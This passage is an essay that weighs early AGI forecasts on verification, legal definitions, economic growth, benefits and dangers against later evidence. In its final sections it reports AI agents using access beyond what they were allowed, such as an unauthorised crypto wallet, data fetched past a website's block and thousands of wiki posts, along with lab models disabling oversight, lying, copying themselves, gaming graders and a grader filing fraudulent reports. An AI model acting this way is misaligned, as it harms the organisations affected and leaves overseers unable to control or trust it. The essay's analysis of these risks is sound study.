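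So far, AI has improved much as Drexler described. It speeds up AI research within companies, task by task and alongside human researchers, and no seed AI has reached general intelligence by rewriting itself. But he has been partly wrong about the systems involved, because the same general model can do many of these tasks and companies deploy it as an agent. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

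Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after the release of GPT-4, still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That description remains reasonable for a company running thousands of copies of a model on different jobs. It is less reassuring than in 2019, when one could imagine each service as something like a translation program, with broad knowledge but only one task.

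### Could anyone build AGI in secret?

McGinnis thought AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs substantial infrastructure and a small number of known technologies, while AI research "can be done in a garage", needs no institution richer than a college, and has many routes to its goal. He concluded that nobody could verify a worldwide agreement to give up AI, and that a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents. Goertzel and Pitt agreed that monitoring would be "next to impossible" once the value of AGI became obvious, and noted that other countries can observe the physical effects of nuclear tests from far away. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure that AGI research could be hidden, because cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect.

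Sotala and Yampolskiy were right about frontier systems. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for these systems, so they can't be built in a garage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) considers AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. It finds that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an agreement would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. McGinnis's argument that verification is hopeless therefore fails as long as the best systems need this much hardware.

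It still holds to some extent in other respects. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing. Ord told Wiblin that many chips are untracked and that nobody knows exactly how many have been smuggled into China. A finished model is also much easier to hide than the project that trained it, because it is a file that can be copied.

The idea that AGI could be built in a garage assumed that the main thing missing was an insight. If so, a small team might find it without anyone noticing, and the hardware already in the world could allow a hard takeoff, in which AGI improves very quickly. If AGI instead needs enormous computing power, the project will be expensive and visible, there will be less spare hardware, and progress will probably be more gradual. So anyone who rejects treaties because AGI is easy to hide should also take a hard takeoff seriously. The garage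 scenario also weakens the case for McGinnis's own policy. He hoped that government support would give friendly AI a head start over less friendly versions, but that lead would be difficult to keep if any college could catch up.

### Drawing a line in law

A law that restricts AGI has to distinguish it from other AI. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building their own system, OpenCog, believed that narrow AI and AGI were conceptually different, but they did not think anyone could turn the difference into a rule clear enough for government policy. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a regulator banned it, and whether a ban on AI trading systems would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing the approved statistical method with better machine-learning code. Parts of OpenCog also worked as narrow AI, so the same code could count as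 either. Two expert workshops had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and had reached no definite conclusions. Goertzel and Pitt inferred that a government could not ban AGI research without also banning useful and mostly harmless narrow AI, and so would not try.

Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, reaches a similar view from a legal perspective. He argues that a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical progress. Existing definitions of AI are flexible, but they are imprecise and cover too much or too little. Some would include a harmless game-playing program, and some would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals. He recommends that laws name the technical approach, use or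 capability that creates the risk, preferably in combination. For example, a rule could apply to facial recognition systems that learn from labelled examples and are used by police.

AGI is harder to fit into this scheme. Nobody can be sure which technical approach will produce it, it isn't tied to a particular use, and Schuett considers its defining capability, generality, too vague for a statute. He suggests that legislators define capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, meaning "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

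That definition does not easily meet his own requirements. Read literally, it covers any program that gets better at chess by playing against itself. If Drexler is right about how AI improves, it also leaves out the most important case, a company in which many systems and people together produce better AI although no single agent improves itself. A definition based on the share of research that AI performs would capture the danger better, but METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests that this share is hard to measure.

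Governments have tried measuring what goes into a system instead. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under this approach, nobody has to decide whether a model is general, a question the two workshops could not settle. It also suits the present market better than a line between narrow AI and AGI would, since the leading commercial products are already general and differ mainly in how capable they are. A developer can count operations in advance, and an inspector can check the count. But the count measures the computing used in training rather than the model's ability, so a company that learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing could drop below the threshold without making its model any safer.

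## What benefits did they expect from AGI?

Expected benefits make a ban on AGI harder to defend. Most of the early writers expected great benefits, but few described them at length. Everitt and colleagues mention AGI's "many potential benefits" in half a sentence before turning to the risks. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention cheaper and faster work mainly to explain why firms will keep automating.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a reason for this imbalance: AI researchers already commonly discuss the benefits of their work, so a report on safety can concentrate on risk. Another reason is commercial, since a company can sell better drugs or cheaper accounting, but hardly anyone earns money by preventing a disaster that would hit everybody. As a result, the expected benefits have had less scrutiny than the risks. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source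 Generative AI* (2024) says that people often ignore AGI's benefits, and argues that the opportunities missed by not releasing it openly deserve at least as much concern as the existential risks of doing so. Among the early writers, the main exceptions were McGinnis, who gave a whole part of his essay to benefits, and Robin Hanson, who tried to calculate them.

### Growth from machines that do the work

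Skilled labour is scarce because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program in minutes. If such programs could do most jobs, the workforce could grow as fast as people could build computers.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from around the turn of the century, put this idea into a standard model of economic growth. When growth is steady, output grows each year at the rate

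*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

Here *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *h* is the growth rate of the human population and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how much human labour, ordinary capital such as factories, and computers each contribute to output. Hanson set *a* at 1 percent and *h* at 1.5 percent, and assumed that computers halve in price every two years, which makes *p* about 35 percent. With *α* at 0.25, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.02, output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years, much as it did in the late twentieth century.

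If machines can do everything people do, the 0.25 moves from *α* to *γ*, growth jumps to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up partly because the rapid fall in computer prices now applies to a much larger part of production, and partly because an economy can reinvest its output in more machine workers, which it can't do with people. This reinvestment shrinks the bottom of the fraction from 0.48 to 0.23.

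Hanson also considered a world in which customers still want some services from real people, perhaps for status. If human labour keeps a fifth of its former contribution, output doubles every 27 months. The table shows two more cases from the same formula.

| Share of labour's contribution that stays human | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 years |
| 80% | 8 years |
| 50% | 4 years |
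| 20% | 27 months |
| 0% | 18 months |

In this model, automating the first fifth of the work halves the doubling time. Governments should therefore see the effect in their growth figures well before AGI arrives, but so far they have not. Either machines have taken over only a small part of labour's contribution, or the model leaves out something that slows growth.

Hanson assumed that new capital is available as soon as someone pays for it and never wears out, but a real data centre needs land, electricity and scarce chips. He still called his estimates conservative, because technology in his basic model improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. When he let technology improve with experience instead, cutting *α* from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to make growth accelerate without limit. It is hard to believe that the whole economy is that close to explosive growth.

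Hanson relied on history in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. The move to farming had sped growth up about 250-fold, and the move to industry about 60-fold. Hanson wrote that after another such jump, the economy would double every week to every month. Applying his multipliers to the 15-year doubling time gives about three weeks to three months, and two past jumps are very weak evidence that a third will happen.

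They are even weaker evidence for when the next jump in growth will come. The growth paper cites a median projection, from Hanson's study of historical trends, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but this had not happened by the end of that year. A 1998 abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* puts a shift to fast growth about 150 years away. The 2008 essay suggests that the next jump is either overdue or due by around 2075, depending on which earlier eras one compares.

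Even if AGI brought record growth, wages might not rise with it. In Hanson's model, once machines compete for every job, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. Owners of capital could still grow richer, but people who lived on wages alone would be ruined unless others shared their gains with them.

### The guaranteed income example

Bostrom and colleagues argue that sharing wealth would at least become cheap. They imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year. For the 2018 world population of 7.6 billion, the payments would cost $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or double about six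 times.

Over the past century, output per person has doubled about every 35 years. Six doublings would take 210 years at that pace, but only nine years at Hanson's doubling time of 18 months.

The example shows that growth makes generosity much more affordable. In 2017, 5 percent of world output, divided equally, would have given each person about $530, and $304 trillion was nearly four times total world output. After output had doubled six times, even rather selfish taxpayers might agree to the scheme. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about animals. A planner who cares only a little about their welfare may allow factory farming while meat is expensive, but will restrict it once the economy is rich enough.

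The example leaves open who would own the output and who would make the payment. An economy of $6 quadrillion produces about $800,000 a year for each person. After the 5 percent payment, $760,000 per person would remain, and it could belong to almost everyone or to the shareholders of three companies. No government can tax the whole world. Bostrom and colleagues defend the 5 percent by comparing it with what the ten richest Americans give, which averages twice that rate, so billions of people would depend on philanthropy for their income.

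The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the owners would feel much pressure to share. Income from capital is more unequal than income from wages, and superintelligent AI could greatly increase capital's share. Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, but both lose their leverage if machines replace them. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* warns of "neofeudalism" if AGI stays closed, and recommends publishing it openly. Open publication would give everyone the software, but most people would still not own a data centre to run it on.

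A smaller gap in the arithmetic is that Bostrom and colleagues' $304 trillion covers only the $40,000 in cash, not the futuristic healthcare and entertainment they also promise. Machines might make those nearly free, but they could not make more land in central London, so rents there might rise as the owners get richer.

### Longer and healthier lives

McGinnis expected AI to help with discoveries that lengthen life, and robots to make life easier for disabled and elderly people. He left the prospect of living indefinitely to Kurzweil. Bostrom and colleagues think technology could stop ageing and local accidents from limiting human lifespan, plausibly not long after superintelligence arrives. People might then live on in bodies that advanced biotechnology or nanotechnology keeps repairing, or as digital minds. Surviving an accident that destroys the body presumably requires a stored copy,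 and medical research can't determine whether the copy would be the same person.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, make the general argument that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so magnifying that intelligence might achieve things nobody can predict. They say that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". Their premise is true but incomplete, because civilisation is also a product of experiments, construction and agreements between people. Many people still die of diseases that doctors know how to treat cheaply, and a cleverer researcher would not help them much.

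Experiments on people are an even harder limit. Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and eight to test it. An AGI that found the drug instantly would cut the total by only a third. It might help more by choosing better candidates, since most drugs that enter human trials fail, or by working on thousands of diseases at once. Treatments for ageing are the worst case, because researchers testing whether a treatment extends life must wait to see how long people live. Better simulations and biological markers of ageing could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that these predict lifespan.

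An indefinite lifespan for people now alive is hard to rule out, but it would be a mistake to count it as a likely benefit. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that technological forecasting is too unreliable to justify giving the necessary breakthroughs less than about a 1 percent chance of happening within our lifetimes. Even a small chance matters a great deal to people who would otherwise die before those breakthroughs, which is one source of the pressure to develop AGI quickly.

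### Helping governments judge other technologies

McGinnis made the more modest claim that AI could help officials regulate other technologies, a benefit he thought especially important for government. He argued that new technologies were arriving faster than legislatures could understand them, so officials might miss a real danger from nanotechnology or let a false fear stop a useful medicine. Unlike biotechnology or nanotechnology, AI can gather and analyse information about every other technology.

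McGinnis describes how AI might help people anticipate dangers. Computers would draw many competing hypotheses from the data and keep those with the best support, and researchers would run simulations with different inputs. AI could then warn of dangers that people overlook, improve the prediction of earthquakes and asteroid impacts, and help governments spend limited money on the most serious risks. None of this requires perfect prediction, and McGinnis says that AI below the human level would also be useful.

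Some recent work supports McGinnis. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, discussed below, cites an experiment in which access to a language model significantly improved people's forecasts. It also describes software that simulates a society of AI agents so that researchers can watch norms and markets develop, which is close to what McGinnis had in mind.

McGinnis's main example supports his argument less well. He observes that few people recognised the risk when energy-intensive machines may have begun to warm the earth. But according to his own footnote, a chemist warned of it in the 1890s, and people in the 1930s thought a scientist who repeated the warning was eccentric. The analysis existed and people did not act on it. An AI could have made the warning more precise, but voters and governments would still have had to believe it and accept the cost of acting. The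 argument is also harder to apply to AI itself. It holds only while AI remains beneficent, so a government that doubts whether its AI is friendly can't settle the matter by asking it.

McGinnis also counted military robots as a benefit. An army that risks only machines can accept the risk of using stun guns, and chemical and biological weapons are less effective against it. That is plausible, but a government that risks no soldiers may also be quicker to start a war.

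### The resources of space

Bostrom's largest numbers come from *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived for a century, or about 3 × 10^9 seconds, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. Bostrom also considered running human minds on computers powered by the stars. He assumed that the resources of one star could support 10^42 operations per second and that a brain needs 10^17, which gives 10^38 minds at a time across the supercluster.

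This argument concerns advanced technology in general and does not depend on AGI. Bostrom and colleagues connect it to AGI by arguing that superintelligence could quickly develop probes that travel between galaxies, build copies of themselves from local materials and prepare the way for settlement. Their later estimate is about 10^35 biological lives or 10^58 digital ones, counting all 10^18 to 10^20 stars within reach over the remaining life of the universe.

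These figures depend on the region being empty of other civilisations and the lives being worth living. The larger figures, which include digital minds, also require that such minds have experiences. Most importantly, the reader must accept the impersonal view, on which a possible future life has value even though nobody loses anything if it never begins. Someone who cares only about people now alive would value distant galaxies only if those people lived long enough to reach them.

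Expansion into space is by far the largest of AGI's expected benefits, but it gives the least reason to build AGI soon. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than arriving early, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of decades uses up almost none of that time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same reply to technologists who complain that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, arguing that extinction could mean losing the whole cosmos.

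### Would narrower AI be enough?

Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, thought that AI was already a general-purpose technology like electricity, able to raise productivity in many industries. They had in mind search engines, route planning and speech recognition, none of which is close to AGI. They also saw enormous potential in healthcare, but added that AI could raise costs as well as lower them, because patients would come to expect more.

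Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) devote about five of the 108 pages of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* to the benefits of AGI. They expect it to raise living standards, improve health and education, speed up science, and make expert problem-solving available to people and small organisations that could not afford it. They believe these benefits outweigh the risks if developers take proper precautions, but they do not quantify either.

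Several of their best examples come from systems narrower than AGI. A specialised neural network predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. GPT-4 helped people practising mathematics for a university entrance test. The need in education is large. Even before the pandemic, an estimated 57 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text, but an AI tutor for these children would not need to be able to run a company or design a weapon.

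Their estimates of the economic gain also vary widely. One comes from Stuart Russell, who imagined AGI raising everyone's standard of living to a level considered respectable in a developed country. That would take a tenfold increase in world output, or a little over three doublings, compared with six in the guaranteed income example. At a 5 percent discount rate, the gain is worth about $13,500 trillion. This is the value of an extra $675 trillion every year for ever, so the estimate seems to assume that the gain arrives at once. If it came twenty years later, the same calculation would give about $5,100 trillion.

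Sotala and Yampolskiy make the best argument that generality matters. As firms automate the easier tasks, the work that remains makes up a growing part of the economy and requires adaptability that narrow AI lacks. Hanson's growth rates therefore seem to require something like AGI. The case for AGI is weaker in tutoring, diagnosis and risk analysis, where narrower systems could provide much of the benefit with less danger. In practice, however, companies now offer the same general models for tutoring children, writing software and helping scientists.

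### What has arrived so far

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. They found it already useful in healthcare, scientific research and education. But adoption was uneven. Over half the population used AI in some countries, while probably less than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The people who would gain most from a cheap AI tutor or doctor are often the least likely to have access to one. Using AI also doesn't always help people, since a student may use it to avoid learning.

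The most striking gains are in mathematics. By the autumn of 2026 AI was solving famous open problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems. These results settle the early question of whether AI can make discoveries that the best human researchers had failed to make. But mathematics is close to an ideal case for AI, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or building permits, and software can often check it. A new treatment has to go through those slow stages, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon people will live longer.

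Productivity gains are harder to find in the economy as a whole than in particular kinds of work. One of the largest estimates is METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research. If it is right, some of the largest productivity gains so far have gone into building more powerful AI.

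## What dangers did they describe?

The early writers feared that people might lose control of AGI, that its owners might use it to dominate or harm others, and that society might change faster than its institutions could adapt. Only the first danger requires machines to act against their operators' wishes. A dictator could misuse an obedient AGI, and honest firms using reliable AGIs could still put millions of people out of work. Alignment research would therefore address only some of these dangers.

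### How people could lose control

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a gradual route to danger and a sudden one. In the gradual route, people grow so dependent on automation that AGIs become almost impossible to replace. Because the machines act faster and with less supervision, people have fewer chances to step in and must rely on the machines to make good decisions.

An AGI would not need formal authority for this to happen. It could run a company as chief executive, but it could also carry out the many small tasks the company depends on. A human executive might then still sign every decision but have little choice except to keep the AGI running. Sotala and Yampolskiy use narrow AI for their examples of machines acting before a supervisor can react. Automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and automatic defence systems have malfunctioned and killed people.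 A stock exchange can suspend trading for an hour without much harm, but a country that relied on AGIs to deliver its food and electricity could not suspend them so easily.

The sudden route requires a hard takeoff, but society would not have to depend on AGIs first. Both routes also require a reason why powerful AGIs would do harm.

### Why indifference would be enough

Yudkowsky gave the best-known answer, that an AI could feel nothing about people and still destroy them because it could use their atoms for something else. His argument begins with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Everitt and colleagues compare it to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot supply them. A superintelligent machine built to compute digits of pi would use its intelligence to compute more digits, rather than decide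 that the task was pointless and switch to another.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom argue that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. The pi machine will compute more digits if it has more computers and better software, and if nobody switches it off or gives it a different task. Acquiring resources and protecting itself therefore serve its final goal, although nobody programmed either as a goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect many such systems to copy themselves and break into other machines without regard for anyone's safety.

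Part of the argument comes from economics. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can take it through all three drinks and leave it with its original drink and three pennies fewer. An AGI that noticed a flaw like this would have a reason to correct it, and so would come to resemble the consistent agents of economic theory. But a consistent agent's goals need not be harmful, since it could want to obey the law or to let people switch it off. Everitt and colleagues also mention an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

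Much therefore depends on whether designers can give an AGI the right goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt they can, because human values are complex and people are often unaware of their own. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they want only things that are easy to provide. Law has a similar problem. The economist James Miller observed that nobody can write down everything people mean by murder, so a statute works only if a judge interprets it with common sense.

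An AGI might be dangerous even if its designers got most human values right. Yudkowsky imagined designers who included almost everything people care about but forgot novelty. Their AGI might fill the solar system with minds that repeat a single, perfectly satisfying experience forever.

These examples assume a machine that can remake the world before anyone corrects it. If a weaker system started altering people's brains, the victims' families would complain and engineers would change the program. The fragility of human values is therefore most dangerous in a hard takeoff, or late in a gradual one, when people can no longer make corrections. The argument also assumes that an AGI has goals. Drexler's AI services would not need a single agent with goals, but Everitt and colleagues warn that a system of specialised tools might behave like an agent even if none of its parts did.

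### Do the machines have to be malevolent?

McGinnis thought the fear of losing control rested on the mistaken idea that strong AI will "necessarily reflect human malevolence". People and other animals tend to put their own welfare first because evolution favoured ancestors that did so. AI has no such ancestry, so there is no reason to assume it will want to escape constraints or take power.

This reply works well against the Frankenstein fear but poorly against Omohundro's argument, because the pi machine has a reason to stop people switching it off even though it has no malice and no evolved will to survive. McGinnis accepts that indifference to human welfare may be the greatest problem, but calls it "much more easily cured" than malevolence because programmers can make AI weigh human values in its decisions. He says little about how, which is the hardest step according to the argument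 about complex values. He also allows that a will to power might emerge by accident, or because developers bred AIs by making them defeat one another.

Other critics saw AGI as an ordinary technological risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, expected dangers no worse than those of other technologies. That would still allow for serious harm, since other technologies include nuclear weapons. Blay Whitby, a philosopher, argued that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against people, and that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority. Omohundro's argument counters the claim about motives. The historical claim is harder to dismiss, but it concerns differences between people, who cannot copy themselves as an AGI could.

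### How people could use AGI against others

The argument about misuse assumes that the AGI does what its owner wants, so it doesn't depend on a theory of machine motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that AGI might give its owners overwhelming military, economic or political power, and that the owners could use the AGI to design weapons or plan a political takeover. Bostrom and colleagues consider an extreme case in which whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The future might then depend entirely on what that actor wanted.

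They say that extreme concentration of power is more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in normal times, but not that it is likely. The lead would have to be large and last long enough to use. A leader six months ahead of its rivals would have only that long to turn better software into control over armies and economies, which again requires a very fast takeoff.

Companies could gain power more slowly. Duettmann describes a feedback loop in which a company uses personal data to influence people more effectively, grows, and so collects more data. Even a very large company may be unable to resist its own government. The small email service Lavabit shut down to avoid complying with an order to let the authorities watch its customers, but a company with a billion users cannot simply close. The government could then gain the company's power over information.

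Misuse could also come from people with very little power. Bostrom and colleagues worry that superintelligence might help someone discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once the idea is known. If one in ten million of the world's six billion or so adults would use such a device, all 600 of them would have to be stopped. The argument depends on such a device being possible, and nobody knows whether it is.

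It also conflicts with the fear of concentrated power. Bostrom and colleagues think that preventing people from building such a device might require extreme surveillance and restraint, and a government with those powers would be much harder to remove. A policy that reduces one of these dangers may therefore increase the other.

### How AGI could disrupt society

Rapid change could do harm even if no one intends it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that governments may rush through bad rules, or write good ones that are soon out of date. International agreements are especially vulnerable because countries typically take years or decades to negotiate them, and the institutions that enforce them are weaker than national ones. Existing agreements might also break down once the balance of power behind them changes.

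Wealth could move quickly too. A firm's business may no longer make sense, and a worker's twenty years of experience may lose their market value. Duettmann expects the groups that lose out to cause friction whether AGI concentrates income or spreads it more widely, since people who lost their status might be angry even if most others gained.

Participants at the Foresight workshop thought that AI would speed up discoveries in biotechnology and molecular machinery, leaving less time to study their risks. Duettmann's report suggests that the cost of harming large numbers of people could fall exponentially, as in Moore's law. If it halved every two years, it would fall about a thousandfold in twenty years.

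### Why the Foresight workshop turned from dates to risks

The workshop's participants had little confidence in their forecasts, and Duettmann writes that their underlying concern was catastrophe, which could happen before AGI or without it. They therefore examined three areas of risk instead of trying to settle on dates: existing weaknesses in computer security, the near-term effects of narrow AI, and cooperation between great powers on the way to AGI.

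Computer security matters partly because an aligned AGI could still run on unreliable machines. An attacker could reprogram it, or a bug could distort how it pursued its goals. A confined AGI could also escape through a software flaw. Insecure computers are dangerous even without AGI. Duettmann cites a study by the University of Cambridge and the insurer Lloyd's estimating that one regional attack on the electric grid could cause more than $1 trillion in damage. Engineers had known most of the techniques for building much safer systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but these were hard to adopt because an economy worth trillions of dollars already ran on unsafe systems.

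When discussing near-term AI, the workshop participants covered autonomous weapons, corporate power, faster science, surveillance and unrest over economic inequality. Some of these could make the others worse. If nobody can tell who launched an autonomous weapon, an attacker can frame another country, and fabricated recordings would make the false story easier to believe. When discussing great powers, the participants concentrated on the United States and China, because rivalry between them could encourage developers to neglect safety.

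This choice made the workshop's findings useful to people who disagreed about when AGI would arrive. It also makes the findings weak evidence of how dangerous the participants thought AGI itself was, since many of the same problems would need attention even if AGI were impossible.

### Was AGI a distraction?

Some critics objected to discussing the risk at all. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures. Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention away from more immediate threats. In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, took a much milder position. It reported overall scepticism about the risk but thought further research would be valuable.

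Sotala and Yampolskiy reply by comparing AGI with asteroids. Even if an asteroid threatens civilisation once every 100,000 years, a high estimate, the chance of an impact in the next century is only about 0.1 percent. Scientists still think the problem is worth studying, and AGI is much more likely to arrive within a century. The comparison is a little unfair, because the impact would itself be the disaster, whereas AGI might arrive and do no harm. But if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, the risk of catastrophe matches the asteroid's even if AGI, once here, has only a 0.2 percent chance of causing one. Few of the sceptics gave reasons for such a low figure.

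The comparison justifies some research, but it doesn't show how much attention AGI deserves compared with war or disease. Nordmann's point would be stronger if work on AGI did nothing for present problems. Better computer security helps with AGI and with present problems, though a proof about the goals of an imagined superintelligence might not help with either.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also consider people who would not mind if AGIs replaced humanity. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that more intelligent beings would be more valuable, and that one planet hardly matters among hundreds of billions of stars. Bostrom answered that intelligent machines might not be conscious, and might have no use for friendship, humour or art. The argument from the size of the galaxy is also weak, because it would make the machines as unimportant as people.

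### What tests and incidents show about loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that an AI could escape human control only if it had the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them that way, and access to systems where it could do serious harm. They found early signs of the abilities but concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. In their evidence, which ended before December 2025, agents still reliably failed at longer tasks. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so those earlier failures are now less reassuring.

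Evidence for the gradual route is still modest. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after they had used it for several months. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer mistakes. People can lose skills and become careless, but these doctors could still work without AI, and society can still replace its AI systems.

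Experiments give better support to the claim that AI can learn a goal its developers didn't intend. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

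Tests of more serious misbehaviour are harder to interpret. Some models in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight, lied about what they had done, or copied to a new server files that researchers had presented as the models' own. In at least some of these tests, researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", so the results are better evidence of what a model can do under pressure than of how often it would do it. Bengio and colleagues add that models usually fail in basic ways or get caught. Models now often recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that an AGI with the wrong goals might pretend to behave until it no longer had to.

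The incidents OpenAI has published are more informative because the agents affected real organisations. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 between January and 6 October 2026. In one, an agent working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically, then carried on. The agent with the wallet decided the funds were "effectively abandoned".

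This is the kind of behaviour Omohundro described, since money and access to data help with almost any task. The agents also seem to have understood the relevant values well enough to raise the question. Early discussions of complex values often focused on how to describe them to a machine, but here the machines knew the rule and broke it. Sotala and Yampolskiy had allowed for this possibility, observing that people can understand someone else's values and still disagree with them.

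Yoshua Bengio has offered a simpler explanation than the pursuit of resources. According to Forlini, he suggested in September that the agents behind the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may have learned to cheat because automated graders rewarded successful cheating during training. The grader in the hospital case also failed to object consistently and marked some of the agent's responses correct. Better grading should reduce the problem if Bengio is right, but it may help less as models improve if resources are useful to any capable agent. OpenAI says it has strengthened its grading, monitoring and security. But the graders are AI systems too, and in the incident of 6 October one of them tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

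OpenAI was also slow to notice incidents. In mid-October it disclosed four from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. This supports the claim that people have fewer chances to step in as machines act on their own. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers were the first to find another case, in which OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of such activity by 26 September.

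These figures don't show how often agents misbehave, because that also depends on how many tasks they carried out. The published cases also come from one company, and a company that disclosed nothing would look safer. None of the cases is a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, because OpenAI could still change or stop its models. But the cases do show that agents sometimes take what they need without permission while doing ordinary work, which Whitby's argument about motives gave little reason to expect.

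### What has happened with misuse and disruption

Computer attacks provide the clearest evidence of misuse. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion. If human effort were the only limit, the same people could carry out five to ten times as many attacks. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. The Foresight workshop was right that AI would find unknown flaws in software, but defenders can use this ability too. In a competition to secure real software, one system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

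No doomsday device has appeared, and the nearest evidence of such a danger concerns biological weapons. One model outperformed 94 percent of experts at solving problems with virology procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Besides advice, an attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, which are still obstacles. Researchers can't easily measure the danger, because running a realistic experiment might mean breaking the law or publishing something harmful.

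There is less evidence about attempts to seize power. Researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into AI systems, which suggests that a small group might one day secretly control a model that many others rely on. It is uncertain whether anyone could do this in practice, and some experts think ordinary security would prevent it.

So far, AI has mainly disrupted work for particular groups. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect tasks in about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, but studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady or grew among older workers. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Losses on this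 scale are unlikely to cause major unrest, although young people who never get a first job may be easy to miss in the national figures.

The warning about slow institutions has held up better. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's first reports under its new disclosure framework, published in mid-September. By then the company's agents had been causing incidents for more than eight months.

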